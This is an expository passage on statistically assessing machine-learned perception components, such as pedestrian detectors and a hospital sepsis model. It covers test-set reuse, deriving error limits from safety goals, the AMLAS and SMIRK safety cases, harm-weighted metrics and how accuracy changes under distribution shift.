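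In these studies, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds images altered to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent but lowered the estimated error in use, as it did for the underwater vehicle. For the wheeled robot, average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that so large a loss can make the component less reliable overall. Estimating error in use can therefore reverse the choice between two models, so it is important to compare the estimates with errors counted in operation, but these case studies mainly compare them with test scores.

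### Reusing a test set

All the calculations so far assume the test did not influence the component. Suppose developers build 20 versions, each with a true recall of 90 per cent, and test them all on the same 500 pedestrian images. The scores will vary by chance, and if the versions err independently, the best score will average about 92.5 per cent. Developers who pick that version and report its score will overstate its recall by about 2.5 percentage points on average. On the 50 night images, where the true recall might be 60 per cent, the best of the 20 scores would average about 73 per cent. In practice, versions of one component tend to miss the same people, which reduces the overstatement.

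Developers can allow for this if they fix the versions before testing. For 95 per cent confidence across 20 versions, each version must detect about 6,000 pedestrians without a miss, instead of 3,000. This correction is not enough if the developers use each result to design the next version. Suppose a detector misses four of 3,000 pedestrians, and the developers retrain it until it finds all four. A second run on the same images will show no misses, but the rule of three no longer applies, because the developers chose the detector for passing that test.

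Evidence from large public test sets suggests that reuse can do less damage than feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and their lead tended to grow. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Both original test sets have at least 10,000 images, so the result is weak evidence that a company can safely keep reusing 50 night images.

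Safety standards allow developers to cite a long record of operation as evidence, but Morikawa and Matsubara note that the software must stay exactly the same throughout that period, which under IEC 61508 is a year or longer. A retrained detector is different software, so its count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. Its developers can reuse the old test images to look for new mistakes, but they need new images to support a new claim about its miss rate.

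## From component errors to hazards

Earlier examples used an assumed limit of one missed pedestrian in 1,000. Engineers can derive such a limit from the collision rate that people will tolerate. To do so, they need to know how often the car meets pedestrians, what else could prevent a collision, and how errors in single images combine over a whole encounter.

### Deriving a limit from a safety goal

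The derivation starts with a hazard, such as a car failing to brake for an object in its lane, and a safety goal that limits how often this may happen. Engineers then divide this allowance between the learned component and any other safeguards, and express the component's share as a quantity they can measure in tests.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work through a deliberately simple case. A car drives at constant speed along a straight single-lane road and has to stop for stationary objects. The goal is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If traffic data show that the car meets fewer than one object per 100 km, it meets at most 1,000 objects over that distance, so it may fail to stop for no more than 1 in 1,000:

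10<sup>−2</sup> objects per km × 10<sup>−3</sup> failures per object = 10<sup>−5</sup> collisions per km

Both inputs are estimates, and the chances that they are wrong add up, so with 97.5 per cent confidence in each, the developers can claim 95 per cent confidence in the result.

The car in this example has no other safeguard, so the perception component gets the whole allowance. If a separate radar system stopped the car for 90 per cent of the objects that the component missed, the component could miss 1 object in 100. But the objects that the component misses may also be hard for radar to detect, so a radar that stops the car for 90 per cent of all objects might stop it for a much smaller share of these.

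Morikawa and Matsubara describe two ways to share the task. The first is to add an independent monitor that checks the component's output and stops it or substitutes a safe value when something is wrong. The monitor must meet the safety integrity level originally assigned to the component, and the component no longer counts as safety-related. This is difficult for a pedestrian detector, because a monitor can detect a missed pedestrian only if it has its own way of finding pedestrians. The second is to use at least three learned components with different inputs, or with different models, training data and development teams. They believe that simultaneous errors in all three could count as a safe fault, but only if the components fail independently.

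A human driver can be a safeguard too, although the operator in Tempe was looking away from the road.

Other derivations start from a tolerable rate of harm. An annex to ISO 21448, a standard for car hazards that arise without a technical fault, takes into account that most hazardous behaviour harms nobody. If people tolerate one injury from unnecessary braking in 10 million hours, and one in 100 such brakings injures someone, the car may brake unnecessarily once in 100,000 hours. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the annex for misusing conditional probabilities and warns that developers cannot assume these probabilities are the same for every system. For example, a car that brakes harder is more likely to be hit from behind.

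The effect of a perception error also depends on traffic, because many errors have no consequence when the road ahead is clear. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates from German highway data that the perception error rate must be below 10<sup>−5</sup> to average a million hours between collisions. The required rate could be quite different on town streets.

Aviation has long used numerical safety objectives. However, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds that the industry's existing guidelines give no examples of translating these objectives into performance requirements for a single item, and do not apply to items that include machine learning.

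### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method's six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

The first two stages connect the hazard to the component. Engineers begin with a requirement that does not mention machine learning. For example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement takes account of redundant equipment and of people who can step in. Engineers then translate it into measurable requirements on the model. In one example, the model must place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position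 and identify people with an accuracy of at least 93 per cent, whatever their pose and in all expected lighting.

Hawkins and colleagues say these measures should focus on the outputs that matter for safety, because errors of the same type can have very different effects. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than misreading it as 70 mph. They also advise against relying on any single measure. They suggest checking the requirements themselves by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them.

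### SMIRK, a worked example

SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its complete AMLAS safety case and predates ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety. SMIRK's operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, at speeds of at most 70 km/h, with a single pedestrian and no other traffic.

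When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A "safety cage" then checks the detection. It consists of simple rules and a second network that rejects objects unlike the training data. If the detection passes, the car brakes at full power.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The braking system can miss a pedestrian, who could easily die, although the driver still has a chance to brake. It can also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing to counteract it.

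They set six performance requirements. The table shows the results for four of them on 208,884 simulated images that played no part in development.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
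| In 99% of five-image sequences, miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image | 99.87% | 97.7% |

The system also met the other two requirements, on position and speed. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, below the 50 cm limit, and it processed well over the required 10 images a second.

The detector alone failed the false-positive requirement, but the system met it with the safety cage. With the cage, however, the system fails the requirement on five-image sequences as written, which allows 1 per cent of sequences to fail. Borg and colleagues count it as met because their results table allows 3 per cent. The percentages in the first row include images without a pedestrian in the denominator. Calculated in the usual way, recall within 80 metres is 99.9 per cent without the cage and 98.0 per cent with it.

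The results by subgroup, at all distances, show where the cage causes misses.

| Subgroup | Pedestrian images | Missed by detector | Missed with cage | Recall with cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 | 96.2% |
| Women | 67,569 | 74 | 87 | 99.9% |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 | 93.6% |
| Running | 56,846 | 716 | 1,882 | 96.7% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 3,538 | 5,134 | 96.5% |
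| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 | 78.1% |

Children have the lowest recall of the three types of person, but 4,035 of the 4,329 misses were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover. Borg and colleagues examined children separately because they were the most troublesome subgroup, and found that the system met the requirements they checked.

The result for men is more worrying because the published counts imply that the complete system missed them in about 9 per cent of images within 50 metres, more than the 7 per cent allowed overall. This is not visible in the average across all pedestrians. The images of men all show the same simulated construction worker. The detector almost always found him, but the cage then rejected 2,546 of the correct detections, probably because he looked unlike the three adults in the training data.

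Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. It braked at the first opportunity every time, including in all four scenarios with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away, too close for the car to stop in time even with a perfect detector. In 13 further scenarios with shapes such as cones and cubes, the car never braked.

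Borg and colleagues conclude that they have provided sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its domain, but they insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Within the simulator, their argument is unusually easy to check, but its numerical targets are weakly connected to risk. They took the 93 per cent target from the illustration in AMLAS and confirmed by testing that it worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions.

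### Weighting errors by harm

Every error lowers accuracy by the same amount, regardless of how far away the object is. At 50 km/h, a car reaches a pedestrian 10 metres ahead in 0.7 seconds, so failing to detect that person may be fatal. If the system raises a false alarm about an object 80 metres ahead, it has nearly six seconds to correct the error using later images.

To compare components by risk, developers can multiply the rate of each kind of error by the harm it causes and add the results. With only two kinds of error, the expected cost per image is

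*C* = π *m* *H*<sub>miss</sub> + (1 − π) *f* *H*<sub>false</sub>

where π is the share of images with a pedestrian, *m* the miss rate, *f* the false alarm rate, and each *H* the average harm from one such error.

Component A in the table below is the pedestrian component from the earlier test of 10,000 images. Component B has a lower threshold. Suppose that a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm.

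| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians, out of 500 | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms, out of 9,500 | 95 | 280 |
| Accuracy | 98.55% | 97% |
| Cost, in false alarms | 1,095 | 680 |

B makes more than twice as many errors but is the safer component on these figures. It remains safer as long as a miss is more than about six times as harmful as a false alarm.

This conclusion assumes that pedestrians are as common on the road as in the test set. If they appear in only 1 image in 1,000, A would raise 11,990 false alarms per million images and B would raise 30,244. A would then be safer unless a miss were more than about 320 times as harmful as a false alarm. A ratio that high is quite possible when a miss can kill someone and most false alarms cause a brief jolt, but the developers would have to justify it.

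SMIRK's safety cage involves the same kind of trade-off. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, so it would reduce harm only if a false positive were more than about nine times as harmful as a miss. This ratio depends on the test set, in which 97 per cent of the images show a pedestrian. On a real road, where most objects are not pedestrians, the cage would prevent many more false alarms for each miss it caused. Some of the false positives were real children whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the labelled ones, so braking for them would have been right.

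### Single images and whole encounters

A car has many chances to detect a pedestrian. If a component misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in single images and its errors are independent between images, it will miss the same person in ten consecutive images only once in ten billion encounters.

The errors may instead depend on the pedestrian. Suppose the component never detects 2 per cent of pedestrians, such as people in wheelchairs, and misses the others in 8.2 per cent of images. Its single-image miss rate is still 10 per cent, so measuring that rate would not distinguish it from the component with independent errors. But it misses about 2 per cent of pedestrians throughout the encounter, 200 million times as many as the independent calculation predicts.

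SMIRK's results show this kind of clustering. The complete system missed about 2 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, about 0.4 per cent of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but 2.3 per cent did. The cage can also prolong an error, because it is designed to keep rejecting an object in later images after rejecting it once.

False alarms can also persist. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, in which a tracker reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 39 consecutive frames, or 19 seconds. A car that reacted might brake once, for a long time, so counting 39 separate errors would misrepresent the event.

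Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not assume that misses in different images are independent. They note that the probability of missing an object in every image cannot exceed the probability of missing it in any one image. If the miss rate is 10 per cent at long range but 0.1 per cent in the last image before braking becomes too late, the component misses at most 0.1 per cent of objects throughout the approach, which would meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the rate is 10 per cent in every image, the developers can claim only that the component misses at most 10 per cent of objects throughout the approach, however many images it processes.

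Testing whole encounters can support a stronger claim. For a limit of 1 missed encounter in 1,000, the rule of three requires about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

### Metrics based on distance, time and the planned path

Researchers have developed many metrics that give more weight to dangerous errors. The simplest of these weight each object by the inverse of its distance, so an object at 10 metres counts eight times as much as one at 80 metres. *EPSM* (2025) combines the time to a possible collision with how severe the collision would be if the car failed to detect the object. Planner-based metrics compare the path the car's planning software produces from the detected objects with the path it would produce from the true ones, so an error that does not change the path adds no penalty.

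*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a metric that checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and places the object no farther away than it really is. Of two boxes with the same intersection over union, the one that makes a truck seem too distant is more dangerous. The paper's NDS-USC score is the average of this metric and the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed.

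A good safety metric should predict collisions. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) trained eight types of detector, saved each at two stages of training, and ran all 16 versions on 36 simulated driving routes. Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their earlier work. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with collisions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The two studies used different set-ups, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

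| Metric | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | not tested |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | not tested |
| NDS-USC | not tested | 0.925 |

Weighting by distance or geometry appears to help, but the evidence is limited. With only 16 detectors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.903 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, which includes the 0.955 for the distance-weighted version. The NDS-USC result comes from the people who designed the metric. Distance weighting also predicted overall driving quality less well than ordinary average precision, because it favours cautious cars that complete less of the route. A high correlation only helps to rank detectors, and does not show whether the best one meets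 a limit on collisions.

Developers can use the same weighting in training. Liao and colleagues changed the loss function of SparseDrive, a system that learns perception and planning together, so that errors on the near side of an object counted more. They report that this reduced the system's collision rate by nearly 30 per cent.

### Objections to weighted metrics

Planner-based metrics depend on the planner as well as the detector. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that a planner's own mistakes can distort the evaluation of the detector. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) notes that a planner trained on perfect boxes may behave differently from one designed to work with a real detector. It proposes instead measuring the error in the distance between the car and the object, which requires no planner.

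Supporters of planner-based metrics can reply that a detector's errors matter differently to different planners. A company that has already chosen a planner should want to know how a detector works with that one, although it would have to repeat the evaluation whenever the planner changed. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), people without special training also agreed with a planner-based metric significantly more often than with standard ones. But agreement with people is weaker evidence than a count of collisions, and the planner-based metrics in Schreier and colleagues' experiment predicted collisions less well than average precision did. That experiment used only one planner, so its results may not hold for others.

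Harm weights are open to criticism because nobody can measure exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed pedestrian. Unweighted accuracy also assumes a ratio, since it counts one false alarm as heavily as one missed pedestrian, which is almost certainly wrong for a car. Developers can make the choice of ratio easier to examine by publishing the false-alarm and miss rates separately, along with the ratio at which their preferred component would stop being the safer one.

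*The missing link* (2021) proposes a separate metric for each hazard, so that different harms are not combined in one number. Each metric counts only the errors that could lead to its hazard. A missed pedestrian, for example, would count towards the metric for hitting pedestrians but not the one for unnecessary braking. Each metric could then have its own limit, derived from the safety goal for that hazard. Engineers would still have to decide which errors can lead to which hazard, and any they left out would not be counted.

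## Why accuracy changes with operating conditions

A learned component's accuracy can change from one place to another, even with fixed parameters, because the images differ. To support a claim about different conditions, engineers therefore need to adjust the original test result or run a new test.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

A component's overall accuracy is the sum, over all subgroups, of each subgroup's share of the data times the accuracy within it:

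*A* = Σ *w*<sub>*g*</sub> *A*<sub>*g*</sub>

Here *w*<sub>*g*</sub> is the share of samples in subgroup *g* and *A*<sub>*g*</sub> is the accuracy on them. Every sample belongs to exactly one subgroup. The same identity holds for recall if the shares are shares of the real positives. The pedestrian component found 420 of 450 people in daytime images and 30 of 50 in night images, so its recall is

0.9 × 93.3% + 0.1 × 60% = 90%

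Suppose a delivery company fits the component to vans that work late, and half the pedestrians they meet appear at night. Recall is then

0.5 × 93.3% + 0.5 × 60% = 76.7%

The miss rate rises from 10 to 23 per cent, although the component's performance by day and its performance by night have not changed. Developers can also start from a required recall and calculate the largest share of night-time pedestrians it allows. If the vans need a recall of at least 85 per cent, no more than a quarter of the pedestrians they meet can appear at night.

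The estimate for the vans is less certain than the original figure because half of it depends on only 50 night images. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 70 to 84 per cent, compared with 87 to 92 per cent for the original test. Collecting more daytime images would hardly narrow the interval for the vans.

Testing components on different mixtures of conditions can also make the better one look worse. Suppose a second component finds 95 per cent of pedestrians by day and 65 per cent at night, and its developers tested it on equal numbers of both. Its overall recall is 80 per cent, ten points below the first component's 90, even though it is better in both conditions. ISO/IEC require developers to test all the models they compare on the same data, which avoids this problem.

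The identity assumes that accuracy within each subgroup stays the same, which may be wrong. "Night" includes both well-lit high streets and unlit lanes, so if the vans mostly use unlit lanes, their recall at night could be well below 60 per cent.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe test data as random draws from a joint distribution *P*(*x*, *u*), the probability of meeting an input *x* whose right answer is *u*. They can split it in two ways:

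*P*(*x*, *u*) = *P*(*u* | *x*) *P*(*x*) = *P*(*x* | *u*) *P*(*u*)

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs *x* and right answers *u* in operation differs from the one in the test. Its effect depends on which part of the joint distribution has changed. One part is *P*(*u* | *x*), the probability that the right answer is *u* for a given input *x*. Another is *P*(*x* | *u*), the probability of input *x* among the inputs whose right answer is *u*.

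| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, *P*(*x*) | *P*(*u* \| *x*) | The vans meet more people at night. A person in a dark image is still a pedestrian, but is harder to detect. |
| Label shift | the class proportions, *P*(*u*) | *P*(*x* \| *u*) | On quieter roads, pedestrians appear in 1 image in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20, but they look the same. |
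| Concept shift | the relation between input and label, *P*(*u* \| *x*) | possibly *P*(*x*) | A bus uses the component. Someone at the kerb is outside a car's path but inside the wider path of the bus, so the same image needs a different answer. |

The names vary. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides, uses "posterior drift" for concept shift.

Under covariate shift, developers can often reuse old test results by weighting each image by the ratio of how common its conditions are in operation to how common they are in the test. For the vans, each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each daytime image a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. This does not work for conditions missing from the test, such as fog, because there are no images to weight. Weighting also does not help under concept shift, because some of the old labels are wrong for the new use, so someone has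 to relabel the images.

Real changes usually combine several kinds. Quieter roads might have fewer pedestrians, but also more children among them and fewer street lamps.

### Measures that depend on class proportions

If only the class proportions change, some measures stay the same and others change a great deal. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and a share π of images that show a pedestrian,

accuracy = π*r* + (1 − π)*s*

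precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)(1 − *s*))

The table applies these formulas to the pedestrian component.

| Measure | Pedestrian in 1 image in 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 82.6% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 94.2% | 86.1% | 15.1% |

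Recall and specificity each use images from only one class, so they do not depend on how common the classes are. The area under the ROC curve does not either, because it is calculated from these two rates. The area under the precision-recall curve changes with class frequency because precision does.

Recall is stable only under pure label shift, where the share of images with a pedestrian changes but the pedestrians look the same. For the late-working vans, recall fell by 13 percentage points, and it would have fallen as much even if that share had stayed at 1 in 20. A supplier can correctly say that recall does not depend on class proportions, but the customer still has to check whether pedestrians look different in the new operating conditions.

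### A bound on error under shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do in new conditions. They call the conditions of the original data the source, *S*, and the new conditions the target, *T*. For any classifier *h* from a chosen set *H*, such as all networks with a given structure,

ε<sub>*T*</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>*S*</sub>(*h*) + ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) + λ

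A classifier's error in the target domain is at most its error in the source domain, plus a measure of how much the inputs differ between the two domains, plus the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on both.

The divergence *d* depends on how often pairs of classifiers in *H* disagree. Each pair has a disagreement rate on source inputs and a disagreement rate on target inputs, and ½*d* is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. If some pair disagrees on 2 per cent of daytime images and 12 per cent of night images, and no pair shows a larger difference, then ½*d* is 0.10.

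The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε<sub>*S*</sub> + ε<sub>*T*</sub> that any single classifier in *H* can achieve. It is large if the right answers conflict, as they may for the car and the bus, because no single classifier can then have a low error on both.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves λ. If *h* is wrong on a target input, then either *h*\* is also wrong or the two disagree. The target error of *h* is therefore at most the target error of *h*\* plus their rate of disagreement in the target. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus ½*d*. They can disagree in the source only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound.

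With a source error of 2 per cent, ½*d* of 10 per cent and λ of 1 per cent, the target error is at most 13 per cent. This bound is a poor guide to safety because misses and false alarms count equally towards the error, and even a component that never reports a pedestrian has an error of only 5 per cent.

In practice, developers can rarely calculate the bound. Estimating λ requires labelled data from the target, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough labelled target data would not need to rely on the source. Developers can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, since the more easily the classifier separates them, the more the inputs differ. But this gives a lower limit on *d*, and the bound requires an upper limit, which is computationally intractable to calculate even for linear classifiers.

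Estimating *d* from a limited sample adds a further correction. For *m* unlabelled samples from each domain, and with confidence 1 − δ, it is

4 √((2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*)

where *v*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on product reviews, using classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each product type. At 95 per cent confidence the correction would be about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews. They left the correction out of their calculations and used the theory to compare sources instead. As it predicts, classifiers trained on more distant types of product made more errors on reviews of clothing. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for setting a limit in a safety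 case.

### Repeating the ImageNet test

Measurements show that even a small shift can have a large effect. For example, Recht and colleagues tried to avoid any shift when they built a new ImageNet test set in 2019. They chose 10,000 photographs from the same website as the original images, Flickr, and from around the same time. They also gave online workers the original instructions for checking the labels.

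The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the original figure was 82.5 to 83.2 per cent, so the fall could not have been predicted from it.

Chance could explain a difference of only about one percentage point. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered almost exactly the original accuracies, which supports their explanation that the new images were slightly harder. Small choices in how people select valid images can therefore change accuracy by about ten percentage points. Two teams who photograph pedestrians on the same streets could easily measure accuracies that differ by more than their confidence intervals suggest.

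### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis.

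Epic's sepsis prediction model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model had a recall of 33 per cent and a precision of 12 per cent, and missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases.

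Part of the gap was concept shift, because the two groups defined the onset of sepsis differently. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan article, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered Epic's definition, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues measured the effect of the sepsis definition alone in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). They ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to clinicians, and compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis.

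| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The patients and the model's outputs are the same in every row, so only the labels can explain the differences. The definition under which the model scores best also differs between the two measures, partly because the precision-recall curve depends on how common sepsis is.

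*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, using a single definition of sepsis. For each system, it used the threshold that gave a recall of 60 per cent.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
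| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but a threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

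The model has its best area under the curve at MetroHealth, but its precision is lower there than at Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. If MetroHealth had Oregon's share of sepsis cases but kept its own specificity, its precision would be about 50 per cent. Precision alone would therefore be misleading about where the model distinguishes patients best.

The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 per cent at Emory. Counting them as missed would reduce recall from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent at Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory.

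The results varied even though each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so a locally tuned model still needs a local test. The researchers suggest that sepsis that begins outside the hospital is easier for the model to predict, and this kind of sepsis was more common at the sites with better results.

### Subgroups hidden by an average

An overall figure can also hide weaker performance in the group with most of the cases. In Dutta and colleagues' results under the Sepsis-3 definition, the area under the ROC curve was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases (74 per cent).

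The area under the ROC curve measures how often a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. It is not a weighted average of subgroup values, so the overall figure can be much higher than the subgroup figures. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. A model can rank them below the sick patients without being very good at telling which admitted patients have sepsis, which is what a doctor on a ward has to do.

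In medical imaging, images from the same hospital can form a hidden subgroup. Pathologists stain and scan thin slices of tissue, and each laboratory's stains and scanners leave recognisable traces in the images. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) evaluates ten publicly available models that turn such images into numerical features. For nine of them, the hospital could be predicted from the features with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy. Errors in diagnosis were linked to resemblances between images from the same hospital.

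This is a channel effect, like the resolution of the cat and dog pictures. If one hospital in the training data sees mostly advanced cancers, a model can use that hospital's stain as a sign of cancer. In a second evaluation, none of the 20 models was fully robust to a change of hospital. Standardising the colours and correcting the features reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Foundation models

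The models in those two evaluations are foundation models, which developers train once on a large, varied dataset and then adapt to many tasks. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this broad training helps protect against shift, but that separate tests are still needed.

*nnFoundation* (2026) reports on models that outline organs and other structures in three-dimensional scans. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their volumes. Across seven pairs of datasets, the leading version, which had broad training, averaged 0.849 on familiar data and 0.749 on data from elsewhere. The same network without that training averaged 0.824 and 0.704. Broad training therefore raised both scores but only reduced the drop between them from 0.12 to 0.10. These are the developers' own figures.

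*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports a larger fall across 15 models for recognising types of blood cell. On images from the original source, all of them had F1 scores between 0.98 and 0.997, averaged over the cell types. On other datasets the scores fell by 34 to 72 per cent. DinoBloom-L, which ranked first on the original source, came tenth on the most different dataset. Artificially changing the stain colours did not reproduce the failure, so a developer who tested robustness only in this way would have missed it.

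It is hard to predict which models will be most robust to changes in operating conditions. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of 15 models, using three sources of breast X-rays, and tested them on 12 other datasets. Two models built for mammography did best on average, but training on mammograms did not by itself explain the differences between models. For tissue images, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) attributes robustness more to varied training data and network design than to network size.

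For chest X-rays, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the drop in performance from one dataset to another depended more on the pair of datasets than on the choice of network. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell much more than the area under the ROC curve. Differences in disease prevalence could explain some of this, as could a decision threshold poorly suited to scores on the new dataset.

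Public tests may also overstate the robustness of the largest models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that common benchmarks are too easy for models such as CLIP, possibly because the huge collection of captioned images they learned from included images similar to those in the benchmarks. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform in a hospital or on a street whose images have never been on the internet.

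### Whether test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

The original test still has some use. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy after a shift. When they plotted the two figures on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 100 per cent, the models in many cases lay close to a straight line. The table shows *R*², the share of the variation that the line explains.

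| Shift | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Fog added to CIFAR-10 photographs | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data usually moved it along the line that relates accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on other data. A developer who improves the first can therefore often expect the second to improve too.

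Accuracies on two test sets can lie on a straight line without being equal. For the new ImageNet test set, accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original figure minus 20.2 percentage points. Finding those numbers required labelled images from the new set. A strong correlation across a wide range of accuracies is also little help in ranking models with similar accuracies. The ImageNet models ranged from about 20 to 83 per cent, but the model that ranked first on the original test set came third on the new one, and the model that ranked fourth came first.

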